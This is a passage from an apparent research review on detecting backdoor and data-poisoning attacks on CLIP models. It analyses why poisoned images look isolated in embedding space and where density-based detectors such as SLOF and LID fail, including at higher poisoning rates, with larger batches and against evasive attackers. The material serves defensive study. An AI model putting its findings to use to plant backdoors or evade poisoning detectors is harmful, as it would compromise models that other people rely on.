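The clean-label results bear on why poisoned images are isolated. One possible cause is a conflict between what the image shows and what its caption says. When a street photo has a banana caption, training moves its embedding toward bananas while the image's content keeps it near streets, so it might end up in a region that neither occupies. A patched photo of a real banana has no such conflict, so if this is the cause, it should sit among the other bananas.

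The ResNet-50 result on CC3M only partly fits this. Removing the conflict between image and caption lowered the AUC from 99.86 to 97.10 per cent, a real drop that still left most of the separation in place. The conflict may therefore add to the isolation, but it can't be the whole cause. The trigger must have an effect of its own, either because it makes the image look strange or because the model has learned to treat it as an important feature.

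The transformer result helps to choose between those two explanations. With ViT-B/16, the clean-label attack succeeded only 19 per cent of the time, so the model had mostly not learned the backdoor. SLOF reached just 71.48 per cent. If strange pixels were enough to isolate an image, the patched bananas should have stood out anyway. The low score favours the explanation that isolation comes with learning the backdoor, though the evidence would be stronger if the encoder had stayed the same.

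The attack success rate and the AUC are also measured on different images. The attack success rate uses triggered test images that show things other than bananas, while the AUC uses the poisoned training images, which do show bananas. As a rough calculation, suppose that 19 per cent of the poisoned images were separated as well as with the ResNet-50, at 97 per cent, and that the rest were at chance, 50 per cent. The overall AUC would then be about 59 per cent, 12 points below the actual value. Some separation may therefore arise before the backdoor works reliably, whether from partial learning or from the look of the trigger.

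### Larger datasets

The lower scores on CC12M and RedCaps must come from what the images are or from how the model arranges them. A bigger dataset can't lower the scores directly by filling up the empty regions, because the reference batch has a fixed size. A poisoned image has the same number of reference points around it whether the dataset holds 2 million pairs or 12 million.

Some of the drop in AUC may come from the clean images. AUC falls if poisoned images become less isolated, but it also falls if more clean images become isolated. On RedCaps, AUC was about 6 points lower than on CC3M for the patch attack and about 8 points lower for the clean-label attack. Many unusual clean images in a dataset would lower both. This is plausible for RedCaps, where people post pictures of particular hobbies and interests, and for CC12M, whose creators filtered web captions less strictly than CC3M's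 did. Comparing the scores of the clean images alone across the three datasets would test this explanation.

For the patch attack, the drop on RedCaps is larger than it looks from the percentages, because when AUC is close to 100 per cent, losing a few points can mean a large loss of separation. In the bell-curve conversion, the gap shrinks by about half, from 4.2 standard deviations to 2.2. The clean-label gap shrinks from 2.7 to 1.8.

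The two larger datasets show that the 99.86 per cent figure from CC3M doesn't hold for CLIP training in general. They don't establish that the figure falls steadily with dataset size, because they differ from CC3M in content as well as scale. Companies train large CLIP models on hundreds of millions of pairs or more, far above the 12 million tested here, so the CC3M results may not extrapolate to those models.

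### The vision transformer

Scores were generally lower with ViT-B/16, not only for the clean-label attack. Using DAO, Huang and colleagues measured 95.27 per cent for the patch, 95.59 for the WaNet warp, 96.06 for the periodic signal and 84.50 for the blended image. Those would be good results for many detection problems, but SLOF scored above 99.5 per cent on such triggers with the ResNet-50.

For the blended trigger, the strength of the effect depends on how sparsity is measured. Plain k-dist separated the poisoned images from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.68 per cent, while SLOF reached 88.43 per cent. So the poisoned images were very far from their nearest neighbours, but those neighbours were often far from their own neighbours too.

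K-dist and SLOF can disagree about which of two images is more isolated. In an invented example, a poisoned image has a k-dist of 0.90 and its neighbours have k-dists of 0.75, so its SLOF is 0.90/0.75, or 1.2. A clean photo at the edge of a tight group has a k-dist of 0.50 and its neighbours have 0.35, so its SLOF is 1.43. The poisoned image is clearly more isolated by k-dist, but the clean photo is more isolated by SLOF.

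DAO did even worse on the blended trigger, at 84.50 per cent. It starts from the same ratios as SLOF, which remove information about absolute distance, and it can't recover that information. On this trigger, each refinement of the raw distance made detection less accurate.

The transformer still places blended images in a thinly populated part of the space. Their SLOF is low because the clean images nearest to them are in a thinly populated part too. An explanation of the sparse neighbourhoods therefore has to allow for the possibility that poisoned images may lie on the outskirts of the data, where everything is spread out, rather than in a hole in an otherwise crowded region.

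Blended triggers may also work through different parts of the network than patches do. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* splits the representation of a triggered image into contributions from each model component. It finds that patch attacks mainly affect attention heads, concentrated in the last layer, while triggers spread over the whole image mainly affect the multi-layer perceptrons, the blocks that process each position separately. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels covers one of the transformer's 196 squares if it lines up with the grid and at most four if it doesn't, while a blended picture changes all 196. These differences might lead to different positions in the embedding space, but this is a guess because the study doesn't measure density.

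Three things changed together between the two sets of experiments, so these results don't establish that transformers as such isolate poison less. The encoder went from a convolutional network to a transformer, the embedding went from 1,024 numbers to 512, and the success of the attack changed, most clearly in the clean-label case. Any of these could affect the scores. A shorter embedding may leave the model less room to separate triggered images from others, and a backdoor that the model has learned poorly may shift triggered images less.

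Fairly simple experiments could separate these causes. Training a ResNet-50 with a 512-number output would isolate the effect of embedding size. Raising the clean-label poisoning rate until the transformer's success rate matched the ResNet-50's would show how much of the gap comes from the weaker backdoor. However, the higher rate would also put more poisoned images in each reference batch. Each model would take about 100 GPU-hours, so a university group could run either experiment.

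### An attacker who tries to hide

In ordinary data poisoning, the attacker supplies some of the data and somebody else trains the model. Huang and colleagues also tested a more powerful attacker who controls the training. This attacker tried to lower the outlier scores of the poisoned images while keeping the backdoor, but detection did not get worse.

If this held widely, it would suggest that the isolation is closely tied to the backdoor, so that a model can't easily have one without the other. But the test covers only one trigger and one poisoning rate. An attempt to evade a detector may also fail because the attempt was weak, and security researchers have often broken defences that had passed their inventors' own tests. Other work has also reduced the separation of poisoned samples.

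### Has anyone repeated the result?

As of October 2026, no known independent replication, successful or failed, has trained CLIP on poisoned data and measured k-dist or SLOF as Huang and colleagues did, although a few papers come close.

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* comes closest to a replication. It compares DAO with other defences on CC3M, using a ResNet-50 and a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, and reports AUCs for DAO between 82.74 and 97.10 per cent, with an average of 92.94. At first sight, this partly confirms the effect, though it is weaker than in the original ResNet-50 experiments.

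The figures in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* are weak evidence of replication. For the patch, blended, WaNet and periodic-signal attacks, the paper gives exactly the DAO values that Huang and colleagues reported for ViT-B/16. Four exact matches are very unlikely to arise by chance in a new experiment with a different encoder and a higher poisoning rate.

Two of those values also contradict other numbers in the same paper. For the patch attack, the paper reports that DAO can catch every poisoned image while wrongly flagging 2.06 per cent of clean ones. If so, each poisoned image scores at least as high as 97.94 per cent of the clean images, and the AUC must be at least 97.94 per cent, but the paper gives 95.27. For the blended attack, the false positive rate of 3.33 per cent requires an AUC of at least 96.67 per cent, but the paper gives 84.50.

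The results after filtering may be more useful. Removing the images that DAO flagged and training on the rest reduced the average attack success rate across nine attacks from 80.37 to 3.71 per cent. The rate was still about 10 per cent for ISSBA, whose trigger differs from image to image, and about 12 per cent for BadCLIP. This suggests that DAO found most of the poison. But the method starts from pretrained encoders, and the models classified about 59 per cent of ImageNet correctly, compared with 16 to 17 per cent in the original study. The experiment is therefore closer to poisoning an already capable model than to poisoning one from the start of training.

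The paper also argues that density scores of poisoned and clean pairs may overlap substantially. It makes this point about earlier detectors in general and doesn't plot the scores of the two groups, so the argument is a reason for caution but doesn't show that density fails to separate them. The paper's own method, CASCADE, doesn't use density. It combines image-caption mismatch with the similarity of poisoned captions to one another, and the paper reports an average AUC of 98.67 per cent.

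*Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* finds that the embedding of a poisoned image is close to the target caption but far from other captions with a similar meaning, while clean images are close to both. This independent evidence is consistent with poisoned images having an unusual position, but it concerns their distance from texts, not the number of images around them.

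## How can poisoned samples be clustered together and still look isolated?

Huang and colleagues describe poisoned images as tightly clustered but with sparse neighbourhoods. Both descriptions can be true because the detectors look for neighbours in a small random batch instead of the whole dataset. If a dataset of 2.3 million pairs contains 230 poisoned images, those images can form a tight cluster, but a random batch of 2,048 usually contains none of them.

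This counting argument explains most of the published results, but not why detection still works when 5 per cent of the dataset is poisoned.

### How tightly triggered images cluster

Carlini and Terzis measured the clustering directly with what they call the backdoor z-score. They introduced it to save computing time. Their success rates required 32 trained models for each setting, while the z-score varied so little that eight were enough. It compares the similarity of two images that both carry the trigger with the similarity of two ordinary images:

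$$z = \frac{\mathrm{mean}\,\langle f(u \oplus bd), f(v \oplus bd)\rangle - \mathrm{mean}\,\langle f(u), f(v)\rangle}{\mathrm{SD}\,\langle f(u), f(v)\rangle}$$

Here f is the image encoder, u and v are two images, ⊕ bd means adding the trigger, and the angle brackets stand for cosine similarity. SD is the standard deviation over pairs of clean images.

The published definition divides by the variance rather than the standard deviation, which appears to be a slip. Carlini and Terzis report average similarities of 0.78 for triggered pairs and 0.1 for clean ones, and describe the gap as five standard deviations. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.136 and a variance of about 0.018. Dividing by the variance would give a score of about 37, but they report scores between 5 and 6 for successful attacks.

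The z-score also shows that the cluster comes from training, not just from pasting the same pixels into every photo. In a model with 5 million parameters, the score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3 with the same trigger. With 75 poisoned images, the score was 2.5 if the patch was always in the same corner and close to zero if the patch was in random places. Above about 300 poisoned images, random placement produced the stronger attack. The tightness of the cluster therefore depends on how many poisoned images the model saw and what they looked like.

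A high z-score doesn't show the shape of the cluster, because it averages over all pairs. An average similarity of 0.78 could mean that all triggered images are about equally far apart, or that they form eight equal subgroups with similarities of 0.95 within a subgroup and 0.76 between subgroups. The z-score also doesn't measure how far the cluster is from clean images, since it includes no comparisons between triggered and clean images.

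### Counting the poisoned images in a batch

The average number of poisoned images in a batch is the poisoning rate times the batch size. The table gives this average for a batch of 2,048 images, along with the chance that the batch contains fewer than 16 poisoned images.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images among 2.3 million | Average number in a batch of 2,048 | Chance of fewer than 16 in the batch |
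|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 230 | 0.2 | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 2,300 | 2 | practically 100% |
| 1% | 23,000 | 20 | about 13% |
| 5% | 115,000 | 102 | practically 0% |
| 10% | 230,000 | 205 | practically 0% |

If the batch contains fewer than 16 other poisoned images, at least one of a poisoned image's 16 nearest neighbors in the batch must be clean. Its k-dist, the distance to the sixteenth-nearest neighbor, is then at least its distance to the nearest clean image. If that distance is large, the image looks isolated, however close it is to poisoned images outside the batch.

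Huang and colleagues consider a batch of 1,024 images with a poisoning rate of 0.01 per cent. If one image in the batch is poisoned, each of the other 1,023 is clean with probability 0.9999, so they are all clean in about 90 per cent of such batches (0.9999^1,023 ≈ 0.90). Most of the remaining batches contain just one other poisoned image. Even if that image is the first one's nearest neighbour, the sixteenth-nearest neighbour is clean.

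The same caution applies to the t-SNE plot that introduces the finding. The conference poster labels the background points as randomly sampled, so the circle around the poisoned point doesn't show everything near that image in the full dataset.

The counting argument also gives a rough limit for the method. With 16 neighbours and a batch of 2,048, a poisoning rate of about 0.8 per cent puts an average of 16 poisoned images in each batch. If they all fall in one tight cluster, detection should start to fail around that rate.

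The limit also depends on batch size. A code comment in the usage instructions reproduced on Ecosyste.ms recommends making the batch as large as possible, and more reference points do make the distances less noisy. But a batch would contain 16 poisoned images at a size of 160,000 if the poisoning rate were 0.01 per cent, or at 16,000 if it were 0.1 per cent. Beyond those sizes, a larger batch should make detection worse unless the number of neighbours also increases.

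### What a search of the whole dataset should find

Now suppose the detector searched all 2.3 million images, of which 230 are poisoned. If the poisoned images form one cluster, each would have 229 others near it, so its 16 nearest neighbours would all be poisoned and their k-dists would be about the same as its own. Its SLOF would therefore be close to 1, the value for an ordinary image.

A poisoned image's k-dist might even be smaller than a clean image's. We can estimate both roughly from the similarities that Carlini and Terzis measured. Two triggered images with a similarity of 0.78 are 0.66 apart, so a poisoned image's sixteenth-nearest neighbour should be at most about that far away. They found that the similarities of clean pairs closely follow a bell curve. If the curve held even for the most similar pairs, a clean photo's sixteenth-nearest neighbour would be 0.79 away among 2.3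 million photos (a similarity of about 0.69) and 1.07 away in a batch of 2,048.

This estimate is crude. Photo collections contain near-duplicates and many pictures of the same things, so the closest clean pairs are probably more similar than a bell curve predicts. The figures also come from triggered test images in a model whose backdoor worked only half the time. Still, the figures give no reason to expect poisoned images to look isolated in a search for 16 neighbours among all 2.3 million images.

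Poisoned images should look isolated again if the search includes more neighbours than there are poisoned images. For a poisoned image, k-dist should jump once k passes 229, because the next neighbour has to be clean. SLOF should rise more gradually. At k = 250, over nine-tenths of the neighbours would still be poisoned images with k-dists similar to the query's, which would keep the average ratio near 1.

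Huang and colleagues don't report such a search, but other researchers could run one. According to their model card on Hugging Face, their released ResNet-50 model has a patch backdoor and was trained on CC3M with a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent. The training code writes a file that lists the poisoned samples, the position of each trigger and the target captions, which a researcher needs to recreate the poisoned images.

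If 0.1 per cent of the images were poisoned, there would be about 2,300 of them, so k-dist should jump near k = 2,300. Comparing all of them and 10,000 clean images with the whole dataset would take about 28 billion distance calculations, roughly three times as many as the published method uses. If the poisoned images still had large k-dists at k = 16, the counting argument would be wrong, or at least not the main reason they look isolated.

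### Higher poisoning rates

Huang and colleagues raised the poisoning rate, which puts more poisoned images into each batch without changing the batch size. This test is related to a whole-dataset search, but no such search is available.

When 10 per cent of the images are poisoned, the results match the counting argument. A batch contains about 205 poisoned images, so all 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned image can be poisoned too. SLOF's AUC fell to 63.00 per cent, not far above chance. The AUC rose to 99.99 per cent when Huang and colleagues used 256 neighbours instead, which is more than the number of poisoned images in almost any batch.

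The recovery at k = 256 is good evidence that the poisoned images were far from the clean ones all along, because the model and embeddings were unchanged. SLOF with 16 neighbours did not detect this distance because it used only neighbours inside the poisoned cluster.

The published algorithm searches among captions as well as images, so a batch with 205 poisoned images and their 205 poisoned captions has 410 poisoned reference points. If the poisoned captions had been thoroughly mixed in with the images, the 256 nearest neighbours could all have been poisoned, and SLOF should have stayed low. The captions were therefore probably some distance from the poisoned images, or else not among the reference points in this experiment.

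At a 5 per cent poisoning rate, SLOF with k = 16 reached an AUC of 99.87 per cent, as good as its result at 0.01 per cent, where a poisoned image almost never shares a batch with another. By the counting argument, it should have failed at 5 per cent, because a batch contains about 102 poisoned images, more than six times the number of neighbours SLOF uses.

Random variation between batches can't explain this. The number of poisoned images in a batch has a standard deviation of about 10, so a batch with fewer than 16 would be more than eight standard deviations below the average.

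The 5 per cent result is also hard to explain if the 16 neighbours of every poisoned image are poisoned too, because SLOF compares an image with its neighbours. In such a group, the image with the smallest k-dist can't have an SLOF above 1. Crowded images could make others around them look sparse by comparison, but each crowded image needs 16 close neighbours, which are then fairly crowded themselves, so at least 17 of the 102 images would be in the crowded part. That is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 99.87 per cent, which requires almost every poisoned image to score higher than almost every clean one.

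### The reversal of LID

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) gives a clue to the cluster's shape. LID detected poisoned images with an AUC of 99.29 per cent when the poisoning rate was 0.01 per cent, but the AUC fell to 0.29 per cent when the rate was 1 per cent. At the higher rate, LID still separated poisoned images from clean ones almost perfectly, but the poisoned images now had the lower values.

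This reversal would be expected when a few other poisoned images enter the batch, because some of a poisoned image's neighbours are then much closer than its sixteenth. For example, a poisoned image with 16 clean neighbours at distances spread evenly from 0.90 to 1.00 has an LID of about 19. If poisoned images at a distance of 0.50 replace four of those neighbours and the other 12 are all at 1.00, its LID falls to about 6.

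SLOF hardly changes in this example. If the query and its poisoned neighbours have k-dists of 1.00 and the clean neighbours have k-dists of 0.80, SLOF is 1.00/0.80 = 1.25 with 16 clean neighbours. With four poisoned and 12 clean neighbours, it is (4 × 1 + 12 × 1.25)/16, or about 1.19. SLOF can therefore still work when LID reverses.

However, a mixture of close poisoned neighbours and distant clean ones can't be the whole explanation at a 1 per cent poisoning rate. About 87 per cent of batches contain at least 16 poisoned images. In those batches, a tight cluster would supply all 16 neighbours, so LID would describe the inside of the cluster. An AUC of 0.29 per cent allows very few exceptions, so LID must be low in those batches too.

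This suggests that the images in the cluster are unevenly spaced. A poisoned image's LID would be about 21 if its 16 neighbours were at distances between 0.60 and 0.66, but about 2 if their distances ranged evenly from 0.20 to 0.66. The cluster might vary in only a few directions, or it might contain small groups of nearly identical embeddings inside a wider cloud, and LID alone can't distinguish between these shapes.

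The reversal makes LID risky for a defender to use alone, because whether poisoned images score high or low depends on the poisoning rate, which the defender doesn't know. An AUC of 0.29 per cent would be as useful as one of 99.71 per cent if the defender knew to look for low scores. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, a defender who removed the images with the highest LID would delete clean images and keep nearly all the poison.

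### What could explain the 5 per cent result?

The explanations below are inferences from the published figures. Huang and colleagues don't report which reference points were the neighbours of each poisoned image, and that information would answer most of the question.

The poisoned images might form a loose cluster, so that even 102 of them in a batch are far apart. They would then have large k-dists, but that alone wouldn't give them a high SLOF, because their poisoned neighbours would have large k-dists too. SLOF would be high only if many of their 16 nearest neighbours were clean images in denser regions. A loose cluster also fits badly with Carlini and Terzis's similarity of 0.78, although that comes from a different model and a much lower poisoning rate.

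Subgroups could explain the isolation at a 5 per cent poisoning rate, but they explain it less well at 10 per cent. Suppose that the poisoned images form about 15 equal, well-separated subgroups, perhaps according to what the original photos show. At 5 per cent, each subgroup would have about seven images in a batch, and 16 or more only about once in 500 batches, so a poisoned image's sixteenth-nearest neighbour would almost always lie outside its subgroup. At 10 per cent, each subgroup would have about 14 images in a batch, and 16 or more about three times in ten. SLOF would fall in those cases, and it would weaken in the others because most of the neighbours would come from the same subgroup.

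At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, each subgroup would have only about 1.4 images in a batch. A quarter of the poisoned images would have no other image from their subgroup in the batch, and should have a high LID as they did at 0.01 per cent. The AUC of LID would then be about 0.25, not 0.29. Moving the subgroups closer together could lower LID, but then poisoned images would also have close neighbours from other subgroups at 5 per cent, and SLOF should fail there. Subgroups could explain both results only if their arrangement changed between the two rates.

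Captions among a poisoned image's neighbours could also raise its SLOF. An attacker who builds captions from templates produces many similar sentences, such as "a photo of a banana", whose embeddings should be very close together. At a 5 per cent poisoning rate, a batch would contain about 102 of these captions, so each would have a very small k-dist. Suppose a poisoned image has a k-dist of 0.90, 14 of its neighbours are images with the same k-dist, and two are captions with k-dists of 0.10. Its SLOF is (14 × 1 + 2 × 9)/16 = 2. If all 16 neighbours had a k-dist of 0.90, its SLOF would be 1, so the two captions make the image look like an outlier even though the images around it are no more crowded than it is.

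Of these explanations, only this one would give nearly every poisoned image a high SLOF even with 102 poisoned images around it. But it requires some captions to be among the 16 nearest neighbours at 5 per cent and hardly any at 10 per cent. The larger number of poisoned images at 10 per cent could push captions out of the nearest 16, though a fall from 99.87 to 63.00 per cent would need the distances to be finely balanced. The explanation fails if the experiment used only images as references, as in the example code that Ecosyste.ms reproduces.

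The number of reference points may also have been smaller than it appears. The example code has a setting for runs on several processors that, judging by its name, pools their embeddings. If a batch of 2,048 were split among eight processors without pooling, each would search only 256 images, including about 13 poisoned ones at a 5 per cent poisoning rate and 26 at 10 per cent. That would explain why SLOF fails only at the higher rate.

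There is no evidence that Huang and colleagues ran the code this way, and the LID result is evidence against it. At a 1 per cent poisoning rate, a pool of 256 images would contain about 2.6 poisoned images on average, and about one poisoned image in 13 would be the only one in its pool. Those images would keep their high LID, so the AUC should be at least 7 per cent. An image also can't have 256 neighbours in a pool of 256 images, so the later test must have used a larger pool or added captions.

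Finally, the arguments above assume that the cluster has the same shape at every poisoning rate. This may be false, because Huang and colleagues had to train a separate model for each rate. At 5 per cent, a batch of 1,024 pairs contains about 51 poisoned pairs. For each poisoned image, the loss treats the other 50 poisoned captions as wrong answers, even though they name the same target. At 0.01 per cent, a batch almost never contains more than one poisoned pair. The two models could therefore arrange poisoned images quite differently.

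None of these explanations fits all the results without an extra assumption. The 5 per cent result remains unexplained, and it means that SLOF can sometimes detect poisoned images even when a batch contains more than 16 of them.

### Embedding or sampling?

The model creates the distance between poisoned and clean images. Random sampling can't, because it thins out both kinds equally. When the search covers one image in 1,100, a beach photo also loses nearly all of its closest matches, but the batch usually still contains other beaches, coasts and boats at gradually increasing distances. Without the other poisoned images, a poisoned image has no such range of moderately similar images around it.

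Poisoned samples appear to lack close neighbours mostly because of sampling, at least in attacks that poison 0.01 per cent of the dataset. An image's sixteenth-nearest neighbour in a batch of 2,048 is roughly its 18,000th-nearest in the full dataset. The 230 poisoned images are only about 1 per cent of those 18,000, so they barely change how isolated an image looks, however tightly they cluster. "Sparse" here means far from most of the data, so a poisoned image can be in a sparse region and still have 229 very close neighbours.

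A clean reference set, which the instructions on Ecosyste.ms suggest for higher poisoning rates, would separate the two effects. It contains no poisoned images or captions, so other poisoned samples can't be among a poisoned image's 16 nearest neighbours at any poisoning rate. If SLOF's performance then stayed near 100 per cent at every rate, the original fall at 10 per cent poisoning would be entirely due to sampling. If it still fell at 10 per cent, the model trained with more poison would have placed the poisoned images closer to clean ones, or in a region where the clean images are spread out.

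## Why would training put triggered images in a region of their own?

The published explanation, from Huang and colleagues, is only a few sentences long. They argue that CLIP groups image-text pairs with similar contents in the same region, so poisoned images, which all contain the trigger, end up together. They add that these images cluster tightly and far from clean data because the trigger is a strong signal and the model is overconfident about images that carry it. The captions are also alike when the attacker writes them from templates.

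Huang and colleagues did not run an ablation, which would remove the strong trigger, the similar captions or the overconfidence and check whether the isolation disappears. Some of their other results are still relevant to these factors.

Poisoned samples can be outliers even without template captions. In a targeted poisoning attack, Huang and colleagues paired copies of one image with varied captions from the training data that mention bananas, and SLOF detected them with an AUC of 99.96 per cent with the ResNet-50. That attack has no trigger, though, and copies of one image have far more in common than different images that share only a small patch.

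The evidence suggests that the model is not overconfident about poisoned pairs early in training. If it were, those pairs should have a low loss, which anti-backdoor learning uses to detect them. Huang and colleagues applied this method to the first 10 of 30 passes through the data. For the patch trigger, the AUC was 27.86 per cent, so a poisoned pair had a higher loss than a random clean pair about 72 per cent of the time. For the nine other attacks on the ResNet-50, the AUC was between 47 and 64 per cent. The model may become overconfident later, and comparing the losses at the end of training would show whether it does. If poisoned pairs still had ordinary losses then, overconfidence could not explain their position.

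The contrastive loss suggests a more detailed mechanism. Most of the steps below are inferences from its formula, and nobody has tested them as an explanation of sparse neighbourhoods.

### The pull and push on one image

For image j, let $p_{jk}$ be the share that caption k gets when the model matches the image to all N captions. Let $q_{jk}$ be the share that image j gets when the model matches caption k to all N images. The logarithm of a share is a similarity divided by τ, minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Differentiating the similarity with respect to the image's embedding gives the caption's embedding. Differentiating the logarithm of the sum gives an average of the caption embeddings, weighted by their shares. Together, the two halves of the loss give

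$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z^x_j} = \frac{1}{2N\tau}\left[\Big(z^t_j - \sum_{k} p_{jk}\, z^t_k\Big) + \Big(z^t_j - \sum_{k} q_{jk}\, z^t_k\Big)\right]$$

Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving the embedding in this direction. The first bracket points toward the image's own caption and away from the weighted average of all captions in the batch. The second does much the same, but its weights depend on how strongly each caption matches this image compared with the other images in the batch.

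In the earlier example with three pairs, the soup photo's shares were 0.08 for the dog caption, 0.35 for the bicycle caption and 0.57 for its own. The first bracket is therefore 0.43 times the soup caption, minus 0.35 times the bicycle caption, minus 0.08 times the dog caption. The bicycle caption pushes the soup photo away about four times as hard as the dog caption does, because the model more often mistakes it for the right caption.

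Image embeddings appear in the formula only in the weights $q_{jk}$, where images compete for the same caption. The loss has no term that compares two images, so it doesn't directly pull triggered images together. They come together only because each moves toward a caption about bananas, and those captions are close to one another.

The formula treats each embedding as a point that can move freely. In reality, all images share one encoder, and a training step changes its weights. For plain gradient descent with a small step η, a step on image x changes the embedding f of another image x′ by approximately

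$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\, J(x')\,J(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)}$$

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the weights. The product of the two matrices is large if the same weights affect both images. Two photos with the same conspicuous patch probably depend on many of the same weights, so a step that moves one toward "banana" also moves the other. This is how the trigger could gather images that never appear in the same batch.

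Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, make a related argument in words. Pairs from one category, such as dog photos with dog captions, have similar gradients, which add up and move the category's representations quickly. The gradients of poisoned pairs are not aligned with those of clean pairs. Yang and colleagues conclude that poisoned images move away from other images of what they really show, and that their captions move away from other captions about the target.

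As evidence, they planted 15 copies of a deer photo with captions about trucks, then matched each image to the most similar caption in a large pool early in training. Most clean images matched a caption from the right category, while the deer matched captions that were not about trucks. They also report that the similarity between image and caption at first grows more slowly in poisoned pairs than in clean ones, which fits the high early losses for the patch trigger.

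Researchers could check this mechanism by recording the gradients of individual pairs during training. If the gradients of poisoned pairs were no more similar to one another than to those of clean pairs, a shared trigger could not be causing the images to cluster.

### Which captions does a triggered image meet?

When 0.01 per cent of pairs are poisoned and each training batch holds 1,024 pairs, a poisoned pair shares its batch with another poisoned pair only about one time in ten, or about three times over 30 passes through the data. Only about 0.5 per cent of random batches contain two or more poisoned pairs.

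Even when two triggered images appear in the same batch, the loss would hardly drive them apart. Suppose their captions are almost identical, and each image gives both captions a share of 0.5. The first bracket of the gradient is then half the difference between the two captions, which is close to zero. The loss treats the other image's caption as wrong, but pushing an image away from that caption would also push it away from its own.

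Clean captions that name the target repel triggered images more often than other poisoned pairs do. The clean-label attack used about 1,600 images whose captions already mentioned bananas, so the dataset has at least that many such captions. In a dirty-label attack, all of them stay in clean pairs, and about half of a triggered image's batches contain at least one, five times as many as contain another poisoned pair.

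For example, a triggered image might have a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption, "a photo of a banana", 0.25 to a clean caption about bananas on a market stall, and zero to the other 1,022 captions. With τ at 0.02, its own caption gets a share of 0.924, the market caption 0.076 and the rest combined 0.0003. The first bracket is almost exactly 0.076 times the difference between the two banana captions. So once the model has learned the backdoor, nearly all the remaining force moves the triggered image away from ordinary descriptions of bananas and toward the attacker's wording.

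Conversely, the loss pushes a clean banana photo away from the poisoned caption. This could separate triggered images from clean images of the target class, and it fits the finding in *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* that poisoned images are far from other captions with a similar meaning.

However, if the similarity to the market caption fell to 0.15, that caption's share would be about 0.0006 and the push would nearly vanish. The loss therefore favours a gap of a few multiples of τ, which need not be wide enough to leave a neighbourhood unusually empty.

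To test whether clean banana captions push the triggered images away, a researcher could keep those captions and the poisoned pairs in separate batches throughout training, without altering any image or caption. If the triggered images ended up just as isolated, repulsion by those captions would not be the cause.

CLIP's loss never compares images with other images. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) tested a second loss during pretraining that pulls each image toward an altered copy of itself and pushes it away from other images. The model was a ResNet-50 trained on about 3 million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. Adding the second loss lowered the attack success rate from 99.94 to 90.72 per cent for a patch and from 99.17 to 88.42 per cent for the WaNet warp, but hardly changed it for a blended trigger (99.45 to 99.16 per cent). A backdoor can therefore form even when the loss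 compares images directly. Bansal and colleagues did not measure neighbourhoods in these models. If the triggered images had large k-dists there too, the lack of comparison between images could not be a necessary cause of their isolation.

### Alignment and uniformity

The pull and push have names in the theory of contrastive learning. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, call them alignment and uniformity. Alignment means that two matching items have nearby embeddings. Uniformity means that the embeddings as a whole spread evenly over the sphere of vectors of length 1. They measure the two with

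$$L_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha}, \qquad L_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}$$

The first average is over matching pairs and the second is over random pairs, with α and t positive. Lower values are better in both cases.

Wang and Isola proved that as the number of wrong answers M grows without limit, the contrastive loss minus log M approaches

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^{\top}f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^-)^{\top}f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

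The first term is smallest under perfect alignment, and the second under perfect uniformity, if any encoder can achieve it. The proof covers a single encoder that embeds both members of a pair. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for captions, so its second term spreads images away from captions rather than from other images.

Uniformity alone would not put triggered images in a sparse region. In a perfectly uniform arrangement, every region is equally dense, and a group that makes up 0.01 per cent of the data takes up 0.01 per cent of the sphere. A tight cluster surrounded by empty space departs from this arrangement, so we still need to explain why training doesn't spread the cluster out.

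One reason may be that poisoned samples are so rare that a real batch seldom contains more than one. At a temperature of 0.07, a wrong answer identical to the query counts about 1.6 million times as much as one at right angles to it. With unlimited wrong answers, identical embeddings making up 0.01 per cent of the data would outweigh all the rest by about 160 to 1, and the loss would strongly penalise the cluster. With 1,023 wrong answers, nine in ten batches that contain one member of the cluster contain no other, so the loss does not penalise the cluster in those batches.

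*Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses uniformity to explain why backdoors often fail in image-only contrastive learning. The attacker adds a trigger to images of the target class, such as trucks. Training aligns two altered copies of each image. If one copy shows mainly the trigger and the other mainly the truck, the model may link the trigger to trucks. But uniformity pushes different triggered trucks apart, which weakens the link if they all carry the same trigger.

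To test this, Sun and colleagues trained an image-only model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. After every pass through the data, they averaged the embeddings of the triggered images and, separately, those of the target class. They then divided the cosine similarity of the two averages by the average similarity among all classes. This ratio was never high for either of the two earlier attacks they tested, SSL backdoor and CTRL. These attacks succeeded 20.81 and 32.18 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 10 per cent.

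Sun and colleagues' own attack, BLTO, trains a generator to produce triggers that keep images close to the target class throughout a simulated training run. It succeeded 91.27 per cent of the time, and the triggered images overlapped with the target class in a t-SNE plot. They also had a lower alignment loss and a higher uniformity loss than the other attacks' images, so they were less spread out. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the trigger changing with each image.

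These results are consistent with uniformity keeping fixed triggers away from the target, but other results in the same paper are mixed. With BYOL, a training method that has no explicit wrong answers, CTRL succeeded 85.67 per cent of the time on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. This seems to support the argument. On CIFAR-10, however, CTRL did worse with BYOL than with SimCLR, which uses wrong answers. The similarity measure also compares only averages, so it cannot be used to tell whether the two groups mix.

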